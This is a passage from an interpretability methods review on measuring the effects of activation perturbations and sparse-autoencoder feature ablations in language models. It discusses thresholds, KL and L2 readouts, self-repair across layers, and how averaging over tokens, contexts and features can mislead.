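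Their explanation is that the curves towards synthetic-baseline activations start steeper. The 10% criterion is relative to the initial slope, so a curve that starts steeper needs a larger change in slope to meet it. This can delay the measured departure substantially if the jump is gradual. Stretching the jump in the example above to five times its width and then quadrupling the initial slope would delay the departure by about seven steps without moving the jump.

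If that explanation is right, departure from linearity is a bad measure of sensitivity. A late departure is meant to indicate a long plateau, where the model barely responds to the push, but it can also come from a steep start, where the model responds immediately. Reporting the initial slope as well would let readers tell these cases apart.

The synthetic-structured activations are closest to real ones on all three summaries in the table, although the earlier comparison with randomly assembled activations showed that this result was sensitive to the unit of step size. Support is weaker for the claim that even synthetic-baseline activations resemble real ones more than random points do, because it depends on looking at where the curve jumps rather than where it first bends.

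### Choosing a threshold

Thresholds avoid the problem with the initial slope because the same threshold applies to every curve. Giglemiani and colleagues used one to compare real, random and synthetic activations as starting points. They pushed each starting point towards random activations and recorded the step at which L2 distance after the last layer passed 20. Real activations had the widest plateaus, random and synthetic-structured activations looked similar to each other, and synthetic-baseline activations reached the threshold soonest.

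So the synthetic-structured activations resemble real ones as targets but not as starting points. The researchers chose a threshold of 20 because it was enough to distinguish the kinds of activation. That is reasonable for exploring, but a threshold chosen because it separates groups will tend to make them look more separate than another threshold would. Repeating the comparison at 10 and 40 would show whether the order holds. In the artificial example, lowering the threshold from 20 to 2 makes the steady direction cross it at a step of 5 instead of 50, before either of the directions with jumps.

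For KL, a threshold also reduces the influence of the model's confidence. In the two-token example, the same logit shift produced a KL 17 times larger when token B started at a probability of 0.5 than when it started at 0.01. The shift needed to reach a KL of 0.5 is 2.2 when token B starts at 0.5 and 4.3 when it starts at 0.01, only about twice as much. A threshold is measured in units of the push, so it avoids most of the distortion from KL's curved scale.

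Its main weakness is that some curves never reach the threshold. If 30% of pushes along one feature stay below the threshold for the whole range, averaging only the other 70% makes the feature look more sensitive than it is. Treating the 30% as if they had crossed at the last step reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The median is safer because it stays correct as long as more than half of the curves cross. Researchers should also report the share of curves that never cross, to distinguish a feature that has a strong effect in a few contexts and none in the rest from one that has a moderate effect everywhere.

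For most SAE features, the best single perturbation length to report is the feature's typical activity, because that is the size of change that normally occurs in the model. Measuring the curvature at zero takes little extra compute and shows whether the local response predicts the effect at that length. If the measured KL is several times what the curvature predicts, some other mechanism in the model became active as the perturbation grew, and the whole curve is worth plotting.

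## Reading the effect at the next layer, a late layer or the output

The response curve also depends on where the experimenter measures the effect. If the experimenter perturbs the activations just before layer 1 of GPT-2 small, a measurement at the end of that layer reflects one attention block and one MLP block. A measurement at the end of layer 11 reflects eleven layers, and the next-token distribution also reflects the final normalisation and the unembedding.

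Measuring the effect at the next layer can show whether that layer's blocks use the perturbed direction at all. Measuring at a late layer shows what remains after many layers have amplified, damped or cancelled the change, and only the output shows whether the prediction changed. These measurements can disagree for SAE features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that mostly track the model's input from features that mostly affect its output. A feature that mostly tracks the input might be used by a middle layer but hardly change the next token's probability.

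### Why the raw distance at the next layer misleads

Let F(x) stand for everything that a layer adds to the residual stream when its input is x. After a push, the difference between the two runs at the end of the layer is

h′ − h = αd + [F(x + αd) − F(x)]

The residual connection carries the push αd forward unchanged. Only the bracket, the layer's response, depends on what the layer does with the push.

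Suppose the push has length 10 and the layer's response has length 2. Whatever direction the experimenter chose for the push, the L2 distance between the runs is then between 8 (if the response points opposite to the push) and 12 (if it points the same way). A response at right angles to the push gives 10.2, and doubling that response to 4 raises the distance by less than 6%, to 10.8. A response of 6 at right angles gives 11.7, which is still less than the 12 from a response of 2 in the same direction as the push.

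Subtracting αd before measuring the length fixes this, as does comparing what the layer added in each run. Both methods give 2 for the weaker response and 4 for the stronger one.

The subtraction also works at later layers, but it serves a different purpose there. If later layers completely cancel a push of length 10, the raw distance is 0 and the subtracted distance is 10. The raw distance is the right measure for studying plateaus, where the aim is to find how much of the perturbation survives, while testing whether the layers react to a direction requires the subtraction. At tokens after the pushed one there is nothing to subtract, because the push can reach them only through attention.

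The push itself can still make up much of a reading at a late layer. Giglemiani and colleagues used a distance threshold of 20 to measure plateaus. Their pushes grew by 0.5 per step, so the distance would have reached 20 at step 40 even if no layer had responded. The push alone would also give a slope of 0.5 per step in every direction. Their curves start with different slopes, so the layers must cause those differences, but some of the gentle early rise may still be just the push.

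### Normalised L2 and cosine distance

Because the norm of the residual stream grows, raw L2 distances from different layers are hard to compare. Normalised L2 distance divides by the norm of the unperturbed activation at the read-off point:

‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

In GPT-2 small, a distance of 20 is 36% of the norm just before layer 1 but about 3% of the final norm of roughly 610 estimated earlier. An experimenter can also divide the distance by the length of the perturbation. A result above 1 means the layers made the difference larger, and a result of 1 may mean they left it unchanged.

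Cosine distance is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the perturbed and unperturbed activations. It ignores changes in length, as the next layer's normalisation largely does. But like KL divergence, it starts with a slope of zero. An angle of 5° gives a cosine distance of 0.004 and 10° gives 0.015, so the curve appears to start with a plateau even when the activation turns at a steady rate. Reporting the angle avoids this.

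Cosine distance also depends on which point counts as zero. Two activations of norm 56 that lie 40 apart have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Subtracting the SAE's constant vector from both lowers the typical similarity to the 0.42 mentioned earlier, so the cosine distance more than doubles, from 0.26 to 0.58, while the L2 distance stays at 40.

### Plateaus sharpen as layers accumulate

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) showed how much the number of layers between perturbation and measurement matters in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. For pairs of prompts such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", they moved from one prompt's last-token activation to the other's by spherical interpolation, which rotates the activation at a constant rate while its norm changes linearly between the endpoints. This keeps the vector from becoming unusually short midway, as it can with straight-line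 interpolation.

They inserted each intermediate activation into the model and measured

relative distance = ‖y − y_A‖ / (‖y − y_A‖ + ‖y − y_B‖)

Here y is the reading for the intermediate activation, and y_A and y_B are the readings for the two original prompts. The relative distance is 0 at the first prompt and 1 at the second. If the layers only carried the activation forward, the curve would be an almost straight diagonal, so a plateau on this measure can't come from the residual connection alone. But the measure loses absolute distance, so a reading equally far from both endpoints gets 0.5 whether it lies between them or far away from both.

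Shinkle and Heimersheim varied the layers in three ways:

- They interpolated at an early layer and read at every later one. Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper.
- They always read at the last layer and interpolated at different depths. The earlier they interpolated, the flatter the plateaus.
- They kept the number of layers between push and reading fixed and moved both through the model. More layers in between gave sharper plateaus, and the same number of layers sharpened them more early in the model than late.

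Plateaus still appeared after late interpolation, so the effect is not confined to one group of layers. Weak effects at many layers can add up to a strong one. If each layer raises the ratio between the distances to the two endpoints to the power 1.1, a relative distance of 0.30 becomes 0.28 after one layer, 0.10 after ten and 0.003 after twenty. The curve then looks nearly straight after one layer and like a step after twenty.

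The earlier finding that the plateaus depend on the MLP blocks comes from replacing the outputs of each type of block with their averages over all interpolation steps. Attention could in principle have produced plateaus, because it converts scores into weights with a softmax. Once one token's score is far above the rest, raising it further barely changes the block's output.

They also computed the Jacobian of each MLP block at every interpolation step and used its overall size to measure sensitivity. This size peaked where the readings changed fastest, and the peak was narrower in deeper layers. The number of neurons switching on or off per unit of movement also rose moderately at the boundary, but not for a pair of prompts without a plateau. So the MLP blocks respond weakly within a plateau and strongly at its edge. However, the overall size of a Jacobian covers all directions, including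 ones the interpolation never takes, so Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest measuring sensitivity along the path instead.

The evidence consists mainly of curves for example prompts in one model, but the three experiments on layers agree. They imply that a plateau's width depends on how many layers after the push the effect is read, as well as on the direction. Along the same path, an experimenter who reads the effect thirty layers after the push will probably find a wider plateau than one who reads it two layers after.

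### A late layer compared with the output

The table shows Giglemiani and colleagues' KL results next to their L2 results from the last layer. It gives the average steepest step, using absolute steps, and the KS statistic for the comparison with real targets.

| Target | Mean step, L2 | Mean step, KL | KS, L2 | KS, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 41.2 | 45.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 52.5 | 58.5 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
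| Synthetic-baseline | 49.9 | 54.8 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Synthetic-structured | 43.5 | 48.8 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Apart from the delay with KL discussed above, the two readings rank the targets in the same order. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding lie between the two read-off points. It does not show that a reading at layer 2 or 3 would give the same order.

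The paper also states that structured and baseline activations differ more with KL, but its numbers hardly support this. In the table, switching to KL shrinks the gap between their average steps from 6.4 to 6.0 and the gap between their KS statistics from 0.20 to 0.19. With relative steps, the KS gap grows by 0.01, but the gap in average steps shrinks from 1.4 to 0.6.

### What the output can miss

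Some changes to the final activation barely change the probabilities, such as rescaling it or raising every logit equally. Many other directions have only a weak effect, as shown by the concentration of the pullback Fisher metric in a few directions. This doesn't matter after the last layer, where nothing else uses the activation, but at a middle layer, later blocks may still use a direction that the unembedding ignores.

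Measuring the output at one token also misses information the model stores for later. A feature marking an open quotation might hardly affect the next word but matter twenty tokens later, when the model has to close the quotation. Heimersheim's 2024 experiments perturbed activations only at the last token of each text, so they could not detect such effects, and Giglemiani and colleagues list the same restriction among their limitations. Detecting these effects requires perturbing activations at an earlier token and recording KL at every token that follows.

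Later layers may also compensate for the change, a behavior researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that after they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated. They also found that late MLP blocks tend to push down the model's top prediction.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, leaving aside anything that later layers do with it. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

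self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. In a test of Pythia-1B on a million tokens, self-repair partly offset the loss of many heads on average, but the amount varied enormously between tokens. On some tokens the repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so replacing the head's output improved the prediction.

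Some of this repair is a side effect of normalisation. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S, proportional to its norm. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything else in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as only a rough guide. They advise against replacing outputs with zeros, which changes the norm most, and suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed during the ablation.

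Self-repair also occurs when a later component partly cancels an earlier one. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later one reads its output and adds −0.7x, removing the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This is the correct total effect to report when measuring how much the prediction depends on the early component. But a small total effect doesn't mean that later layers make little use of the component.

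The choice of step size matters here too. If compensating components switched on only after serious damage, a small enough push would reveal the uncompensated effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge short statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers changed the activity of these neurons by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the activity is unchanged, at λ = −1 it takes its value from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

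contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and negative for 52 of those. Directions with negative slopes oppose the signal in the undamaged model and oppose it less as the signal weakens. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Within this range, compensation shrinks in proportion to the push, so a smaller push does not avoid it.

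A counterweight can easily look like a previously inactive backup. A direction whose own contribution is 2 and whose slope is −2 contributes nothing at λ = 1 and 2 at λ = 0, so it would appear irrelevant in an ordinary ablation of the undamaged model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes how to find such components by ablating each candidate once with the main components in place and once with them removed, then ranking the candidates by how much their effect grows.

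The straight-line result needs some caution because it comes from one task and one answer token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the later directions because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The additional doses also lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might fit too. A smaller test in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model chooses between two names, gave the same pattern in seven of ten attention heads. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes the researchers checked in the larger models. This doesn't directly contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, which comes from heads on ordinary text and a different kind of ablation.

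All this work concerns neurons, heads and layers, so how much later layers compensate for a push along an SAE feature is an open question. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block of a vision model with random perturbations of the same norm at the same place. Compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the perturbation. If language models behave similarly, later layers might compensate for a push along a feature but not for an equally long random push. KL at the output would then understate the difference between the two, which could be visible at the next layer once the push is subtracted.

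### What a hidden-layer distance can overstate

A large distance at a hidden layer does not necessarily mean a large effect, because the distance depends on the coordinates the model uses for its activations. Picozzi points out that one could apply any invertible linear change to those coordinates and adjust the later computation to undo it. This can change the distances while leaving every prediction the same.

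Dividing by another distance does not solve this. Suppose a reading at (1, 0) lies at distance 1 from each of two endpoints, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the relative distance is 0.5. If the model stored the first coordinate at ten times the scale, the distances would be 10 and 1, and the relative distance would be 0.91. An experimenter would conclude that the activation had nearly reached the second endpoint, even though the model behaved identically.

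Picozzi also compared how ten models ranked pairs of texts from most to least similar. When he measured similarity by the next-token distributions, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.88. When he measured it by activations, the average was 0.62 at a middle layer and 0.61 at the last. Distances between activations therefore seem to depend more on the particular model than distances between next-token distributions do.

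This is a serious problem for comparing distances between models, and a smaller one within a model. Training has fixed a single model's coordinates, so distances for two directions read at the same point are on the same scale. Even so, a few coordinates with large values can dominate the L2 distance without dominating what later layers read. If a direction produces a large distance at a late layer but almost no KL at this token or any later one, it has probably moved the activation in a way that the model hardly uses.

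### Reading the change through other features

A distance gives the size of a change but not its content. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, kept the whole vector of logit changes instead. They ablated the same feature in up to 64 contexts and tested whether these changes pointed in a consistent direction. Their features came from three kinds of SAE after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared each ablation with the SAE's full reconstruction, not with the original activation, so the two runs differed only in the ablated feature.

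Ablating a feature always moves the activation along the same line, but it rarely changed the logits in one consistent direction. Among features selected for their role in linking cities to countries, 10,632 were active in enough contexts to analyse. Only 25 of these had a consistent direction of effect on the logits, and about 19% showed some other low-dimensional pattern. Among 239 features selected because they were active throughout copying, rule-following and similar tasks, only three had a consistent direction of effect.

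Removing nine features of this last kind together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. One would expect an inconsistent direction from a feature that helps to copy a word, because the word changes from one prompt to the next. Testing for a fixed change in particular logits would miss such a feature.

The geometry of raw logits gives a token with negligible probability as much weight as a likely one, and it counts a uniform shift in all logits as a change even though the probabilities stay the same. Hoang and colleagues also note that the logits combine the effects of everything after layer 12, and they suggest repeating the analysis at successive layers to find where a feature's effect spreads out.

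An experimenter could do this by passing the activations at a later layer through a second SAE and recording how much each of its features changes:

Δfⱼ = fⱼ(h′) − fⱼ(h)

This gives a list of later features that rose or fell, which is much easier to interpret than a distance. But the residual connection carries the push forward here too, so a feature in the second SAE that points almost the same way as the push will rise even if the layers in between do nothing. Comparing fⱼ(h′) with fⱼ(h + αd) corrects for this, since h + αd is the activation that would have resulted if those layers had not responded to the push.

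The second SAE can also create a plateau. Its encoder keeps a feature at zero until the feature's pre-activation is high enough, so the feature's response curve may start flat even though the activation itself is changing steadily. Any part of the change that the second SAE fails to capture is missing from the measurement.

SAEs trained separately on each layer may split activations differently, which makes it hard to follow an effect through the model. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the features at each layer to predict those at the next, working backwards from the output. In eight language models, this gave a closer match between neighbouring layers than comparable methods. Because they trained for that match, it is weak evidence that the model itself computes one feature from the other. They use ablations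 as a separate check.

Kaneko and colleagues also compare interventions that shift the output distribution by the same amount, whereas most perturbation studies compare perturbations of the same length. Matching by output shift makes sense when measuring changes in later features. Two perturbations with the same KL may change quite different features before the output, and neither KL nor a hidden-layer distance would show this.

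## Averaging over token positions, contexts and features

A response curve describes one push at one token of one text. To say anything general about a feature, an experimenter has to repeat the push many times and combine the results. That involves up to four separate averages:

- over the positions pushed, which may be one token in each text or all of them;
- over the positions read, which may include tokens after the pushed one;
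- over contexts, which may be random text or text where the feature is active;
- over features, which may be the strongest ones or a random sample.

The table shows how differently four studies made these choices.

| Study | Positions pushed | Positions read | Contexts | Directions | Summary over contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee, main experiment | All 128 | All 128 | 16,000 | SAE reconstruction errors | Mean |
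| Lee and Heimersheim | All 128 | All 128 | 16,000 | Random features that are inactive in the text | Mean |
| Giglemiani and colleagues | Last of 10 | Last | 1,000 | Towards other activations | Distribution of jump positions |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Last of 5 | Last | 30 | 33 most active features, among others | Median |

### Pushing one token or all of them

If an experimenter perturbs every token, the output at token 100 also reflects the 99 earlier perturbations, which affect it through attention. Suppose ten perturbations each shift the logits by the same small amount. If the shifts all point the same way, the total shift is ten times as large as a single one, and KL divergence is about 100 times as large because it grows quadratically. If the shifts are unrelated, the total grows with the square root of their number, and KL is about ten times as large. Two kinds of perturbation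 that produce the same KL at a single token could therefore differ tenfold when applied to every token.

Pushing a single token avoids this, but the experimenter still has to combine the readings from that token and later ones. Suppose KL is 0.10 at the pushed token and 0.005 at each of the next 16. The mean over all 17 positions is about 0.011, and including more of the later tokens would lower it further. The sum is 0.18, of which 44% comes from later tokens. The sum is easier to interpret because, if the original model writes the continuation, the expected sum equals the KL divergence between the original and perturbed distributions over whole continuations.

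### SAE errors against random noise

In a March 2024 experiment, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstruction errors with random noise and checked whether perturbing every token caused the difference he found. He used GPT-2 small and residual-stream SAEs with 32 features for each of the model's 768 dimensions. He tested them on 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, about 2 million tokens in total.

He replaced the activation x at every token with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, one layer at a time, and measured KL. He then repeated the run with x plus an isotropic random vector of the same length as the reconstruction error. On average, the reconstruction produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL as the random vector, depending on the layer. It also increased loss two to four times as much on average. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

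Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but they raise KL because of the direction of their error, not because they are shorter. When Gurnee scaled the original activations down to the norms of their reconstructions without changing their direction, KL stayed close to zero. Scaling the reconstructions up to the original norms made KL slightly higher.

Gurnee plotted histograms of KL over all tokens and saw that the whole distribution had shifted upwards, so a handful of tokens with very high KL did not produce the gap in the averages.

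To test whether errors add up across tokens, he replaced the activation at token 32 only. He measured KL at that token and the next 16, averaging over 16,000 contexts. Every kind of replacement now produced less KL, but at tokens 32 and 33 the reconstruction still gave more than twice as much as random noise in every layer, except at token 33 for layer 11. A change entering layer 11 has only one attention block left to carry it to the next token, which may explain the exception. Accumulated errors therefore can't explain the whole gap, though they could account for part of the larger ratios in the main experiment.

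Gurnee also broke the KL down by position in the text, which would show whether the gap came only from the start of each sequence, where norms are often unusually large. The gap also appeared when he changed only token 32, so it does not depend on changing the first tokens. But he reported some relationship between position and the size of the gap, so his ratios may not hold for texts much longer than 128 tokens.

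For his last check, Gurnee took single tokens at position 48, drew 500 random vectors of the right length for each at layer 6, and compared the reconstruction's KL with the whole distribution of KLs from the random vectors. With only one random vector per token, a large gap at one token could just reflect an unusually harmless draw, but with 500 this is very unlikely. Many reconstructions had about the KL expected from random noise, and many others had a far higher one.

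This is compatible with the histograms. Suppose random noise gives KLs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on four tokens, and the reconstruction gives 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the same tokens. Sorted by size, every value is 0.1 higher for the reconstruction, so the whole distribution has shifted even though only the first token's KL differs. Two separate histograms can't show this, so the experimenter has to compare the two measurements token by token.

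The variation between tokens is also evidence about why SAE errors do more damage. A commenter suggested that SAE errors lie along true features, so error correction does not suppress them as it does random noise. The average ratio on its own fits this theory well. Gurnee found the basic argument sensible, but replied that if it were right, the reconstruction should always land far out in the tail of the random distribution. It often didn't, so he thought the real explanation was more complicated.

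Gurnee expressed each token's gap in standard deviations of the random KLs, which helps in judging whether the gap is due to chance but not how large it is. If random vectors give KLs of 0.010 ± 0.001 at one token, a reconstruction with a KL of 0.020 is ten standard deviations above their mean but hardly changes the prediction. If random vectors give KLs of 0.5 ± 0.3 at another token, a reconstruction with a KL of 1.1 is only two standard deviations above their mean but changes the prediction much more.

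Averages for particular tokens can mislead too. Gurnee listed the 20 tokens with the largest average gaps among those that occurred at least five times, and they looked rare. A commenter wondered whether the model had learned too little about them. Gurnee thought the pattern was mostly due to noise, because averages over a few occurrences vary more, which puts rare tokens at both ends of any ranking. If the gap has a standard deviation of 1 between occurrences, the average for a token seen five times has a standard error of 0.45, compared with 0.014 for one seen 5,000 times. Across all tokens, he found almost no correlation between frequency and gap.

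None of these checks could show whether isotropic noise was a fair baseline. Gurnee listed an unfair baseline as a possible explanation, and Lee and Heimersheim later repeated the comparison with other random directions.

### When every context has its own threshold

Averaging response curves can remove the very feature an experimenter is looking for. Suppose that in each context c the effect is zero until the step reaches a threshold τ_c, and then jumps to a height H. The average curve is

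mean effect at α = H × (share of contexts with τ_c ≤ α)

The average curve is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds, multiplied by H. It is a smooth ramp even though each context's curve is a sharp step, and its slope at α depends on how many contexts have thresholds near α.

The data from GPT-2 small suggest that this happens. When Giglemiani and colleagues pushed towards real activations, the steepest point came at step 41 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 steps. If every jump were instantaneous and their positions were normally distributed, the average curve would still rise gradually, from 16% of its final height at step 31 to 84% at step 51, which is a distance of 10. With relative steps the spread is narrower, so the average curve is somewhat sharper.

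Thresholds may also differ between contexts because of the geometry of activation space. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) describes regions of activation space within which the model's output hardly changes, and finds that they are much larger than the regions in which the network is exactly linear. If activation space has this structure, a context's threshold is the distance from its activation to the edge of its region in the direction of the perturbation. That distance will vary between contexts even if the direction stays the same.

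The spread of thresholds can also make two average curves cross. Take two directions whose thresholds both average 40, with standard deviations of 5 and 15. At a step of 20, almost no contexts have jumped for the narrow direction but 9% have for the wide one, so the wide one looks more sensitive. At a step of 60, nearly all contexts have jumped for the narrow direction but only 91% for the wide one, so the order reverses. The two directions differ only in how much their thresholds vary across contexts, but an experimenter who saw only the average curves might conclude that the model handles small and large pushes along them differently.

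Unlike the mean, the pointwise median of a set of step functions is itself a step, located at the median threshold, because it stays at zero until half of the functions have jumped. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take the median over 30 contexts before finding the angle at which the curve crosses their threshold. For curves that only rise, this gives nearly the same answer as finding the angle in each context and taking the median of the angles. The median curve preserves the sharpness of the jump but does not show how much its position varies across contexts.

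To keep both, an experimenter can record each context's threshold and plot the distribution. If each curve has a clear jump, aligning the curves at their jumps before averaging also recovers the typical shape of a jump.

Lee and Heimersheim raised the problem in their own work. They used the mean because they assumed that functionally important directions would cause a larger change on average, but their limitations section warns that relying only on the mean may oversimplify and that the shape of each curve could also be important. In the individual curves they looked at, covariance-matched directions generally changed the output more than isotropic ones, as in the averages, but "the pattern was not as clear-cut".

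Their main comparison of random directions gave the same result when they increased the data from 2 million to 15 million tokens, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain their average curves. But averaging hides differences between contexts, no matter how much data they use.

### Rare, large effects

The mean and the median also differ when a few contexts respond much more strongly than the rest. If 99 contexts have a KL of 0.01 and one has a KL of 5, the median is 0.01 and the mean is 0.06, which is not close to the KL of any context. The one large value accounts for 83% of the total.

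The median is not affected by outliers, but it can hide the large effects in a few contexts that one would expect from a specialised feature. For example, a feature that matters only when the model has to close a quotation may have a median effect of zero and still be essential. The mean is the right measure of total damage over a body of text, and the median of the effect in a typical context. Reporting both, along with the 90th and 99th percentiles, takes one line.

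A small sample can easily miss such a feature. If one context in 100 responds strongly, a random sample of 30 contexts has a 74% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 100 still has a 37% chance. If the 30 contexts include no strong responses, repeatedly resampling from them would give a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) gives an extreme example. It made tiny perturbations, near the limit of 32-bit precision, in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and divided the change in the model's internal representation from one perturbation to the next by the step size. The median was exactly 0.0, while the mean was orders of magnitude larger. Because of rounding, most steps changed nothing, but occasionally a step produced a jump, and dividing that jump by the tiny step size gave a huge slope. Reporting only the median or only the mean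 would therefore make the model look either perfectly stable or chaotic at this scale.

Averaging over features has the same problem. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated features that respond to a single word or number and measured the change in that token's logit. They report both the average change and the share of features whose ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1.

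| Type of token | Average logit change | Share of features above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | −0.033 | 9% |

The average effect is about eight times as large for numbers as for content nouns. The share of features with a noticeable effect is 4.5 times as large, so the difference probably comes more from how many features matter than from how much each one matters. This split is approximate, because many effects just below the 0.1 cutoff could add up. The share also includes features whose ablation raised the token's logit, because it counts effects of either sign.

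### Effects that cancel and effects that disappear

Effects in different contexts can cancel when the experimenter averages changes in loss or logits, but not when averaging KL, which is never negative. Averaging the absolute values of loss or logit changes also prevents cancellation, but then noise can't cancel either. If the changes are pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average absolute size is about 0.08 however many contexts the experimenter uses. Noise also raises the average KL, so with either measure an average above zero means little without a baseline.

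Whole vectors of logit changes cancel even more readily when averaged. Hoang and colleagues found that ablating the same feature in different contexts rarely moved the logits in a consistent direction. If the changes were vectors of length 1 pointing in unrelated directions, their average over 300 contexts would have a length of about 0.06.

In a forum report on GPT-2 small, for example, the author placed an SAE before each of the twelve layers and traced which features affected which others while the model completed short texts such as "Copyright (C". The resulting chains of features seemed to have clear meanings, such as being inside parentheses, and ablating them in suitable prompts changed related tokens. When the author ran the ablations on hundreds of short, random snippets from OpenWebText, the average logit changes showed no clear signal, only what the author described as a layer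 of noise.

The author took this as a sign that the features' roles depend heavily on context, but was disappointed that the effect in unrelated text was not zero. A commenter suggested that almost every feature might depend on almost every other to some extent. A simpler possibility is that active features had real effects in different directions that largely cancelled. Zeroing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so the noise must come from snippets where some of the ablated features were active, unless the setup introduced some other change. Separating the snippets by whether the features were active, and measuring KL as well as logits, would help distinguish these explanations.

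Inactive tokens also dilute an average. If a feature is active on a fraction a of tokens, and its effect is confined to those tokens, then

mean over all tokens = a × mean over active tokens

In an SAE with 24,576 features and an L0 of 50, the average feature is active on about 0.2% of tokens. If a feature is active that often and has a KL of 0.1 wherever it is active, its average KL over all tokens is 0.0002. Ranking features by this average favours those that are active often. That is reasonable for finding the features that contribute most to the model's overall performance, but it hides rare features with strong effects.

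*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives an example with a known task. GPT-2 small had to choose between two names, and the correct name came from a pool of 16. Ablating a feature that promotes one name lowered the logit difference by about 0.7 on prompts where that name was correct, and had almost no effect on the others. If each name is correct equally often, the average drop over all prompts is only about 0.04.

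Accuracy can hide the effect even on the right prompts. The model's average logit difference was 3.73, so the model can lose 0.7 on a typical prompt and still answer correctly. Munigety ablated 15 such features together, and the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. The task therefore doesn't require these features, but the model may still use them.

### Choosing the contexts and the features

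Testing a feature only where it is active, as Jack Lindsey did in his ablation and doubling experiments, removes the dilution. But an active feature can have a weak or strong activation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tests each feature on the text that activates it most strongly, at the token where its activity peaks. Ablating features that its method had flagged as semantic gave a median KL between 0.02 and 0.38, depending on the layer and SAE. For comparison features that were active at the same token and had similar decoder norms, the median was between 0.0001 and 0.005.

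These numbers describe features at their strongest, so they are little guide to the features' effects at ordinary activity. The comparison probably also overstates how unusual the flagged features are. The flagged feature is at its peak, but the comparison feature may not be, so ablating the flagged feature may be a much larger perturbation. In the quadratic range, a tenfold difference in activity is enough to produce a hundredfold difference in KL.

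Hoang and colleagues' controls handle this better. They compared each set of task-related features with 20 random sets of the same size, matched by how often and how strongly the features were active. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, ablating the task-related features lowered accuracy more than ablating the matched sets did on average. The drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, so an average over the 12 would not describe most of them well. Twenty random sets are enough to show a large difference, but even if ablating the task-related set lowers accuracy more than ablating any of the 20, the p-value can be no smaller than 1/21, or just under 0.05.

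Adding an inactive feature, as Lee and Heimersheim did, applies a perturbation of the same length at every token, so inactive tokens don't dilute the result, but it may insert the feature where it makes no sense. For example, adding a feature for chemical formulas to a recipe measures how the model reacts to an out-of-place signal, which may not resemble the feature's role in a chemistry paper.

Most SAE features are rare, so a uniform random sample consists mainly of rare features. Choosing the most active features instead gives a sample of frequent ones. The 33 features that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested are 0.2% of the SAE's roughly 16,000, and very frequent features may have more general roles than the rest. Sampling features in proportion to how often they are active gives a result for the typical active feature on a typical token. An experimenter who divides the features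 into frequency bands and samples from each can report all three results from the same data.

### How many independent measurements are there?

Two million tokens sound like two million measurements, but tokens from the same text share a topic, an author and a style. When the experimenter pushes every token, they also share many of the same earlier pushes. If n tokens come in texts of m tokens each, and measurements within a text have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent measurements is

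n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For Gurnee's sequences, m is 128. If ρ were 0.1, the 2 million tokens would be equivalent to about 150,000 independent ones, and the true standard error would be 3.7 times the one calculated from the raw token count. With so much data, this correction matters little for a twofold gap in KL, but it matters much more for a loss change of 0.001 or an experiment with 50 texts.

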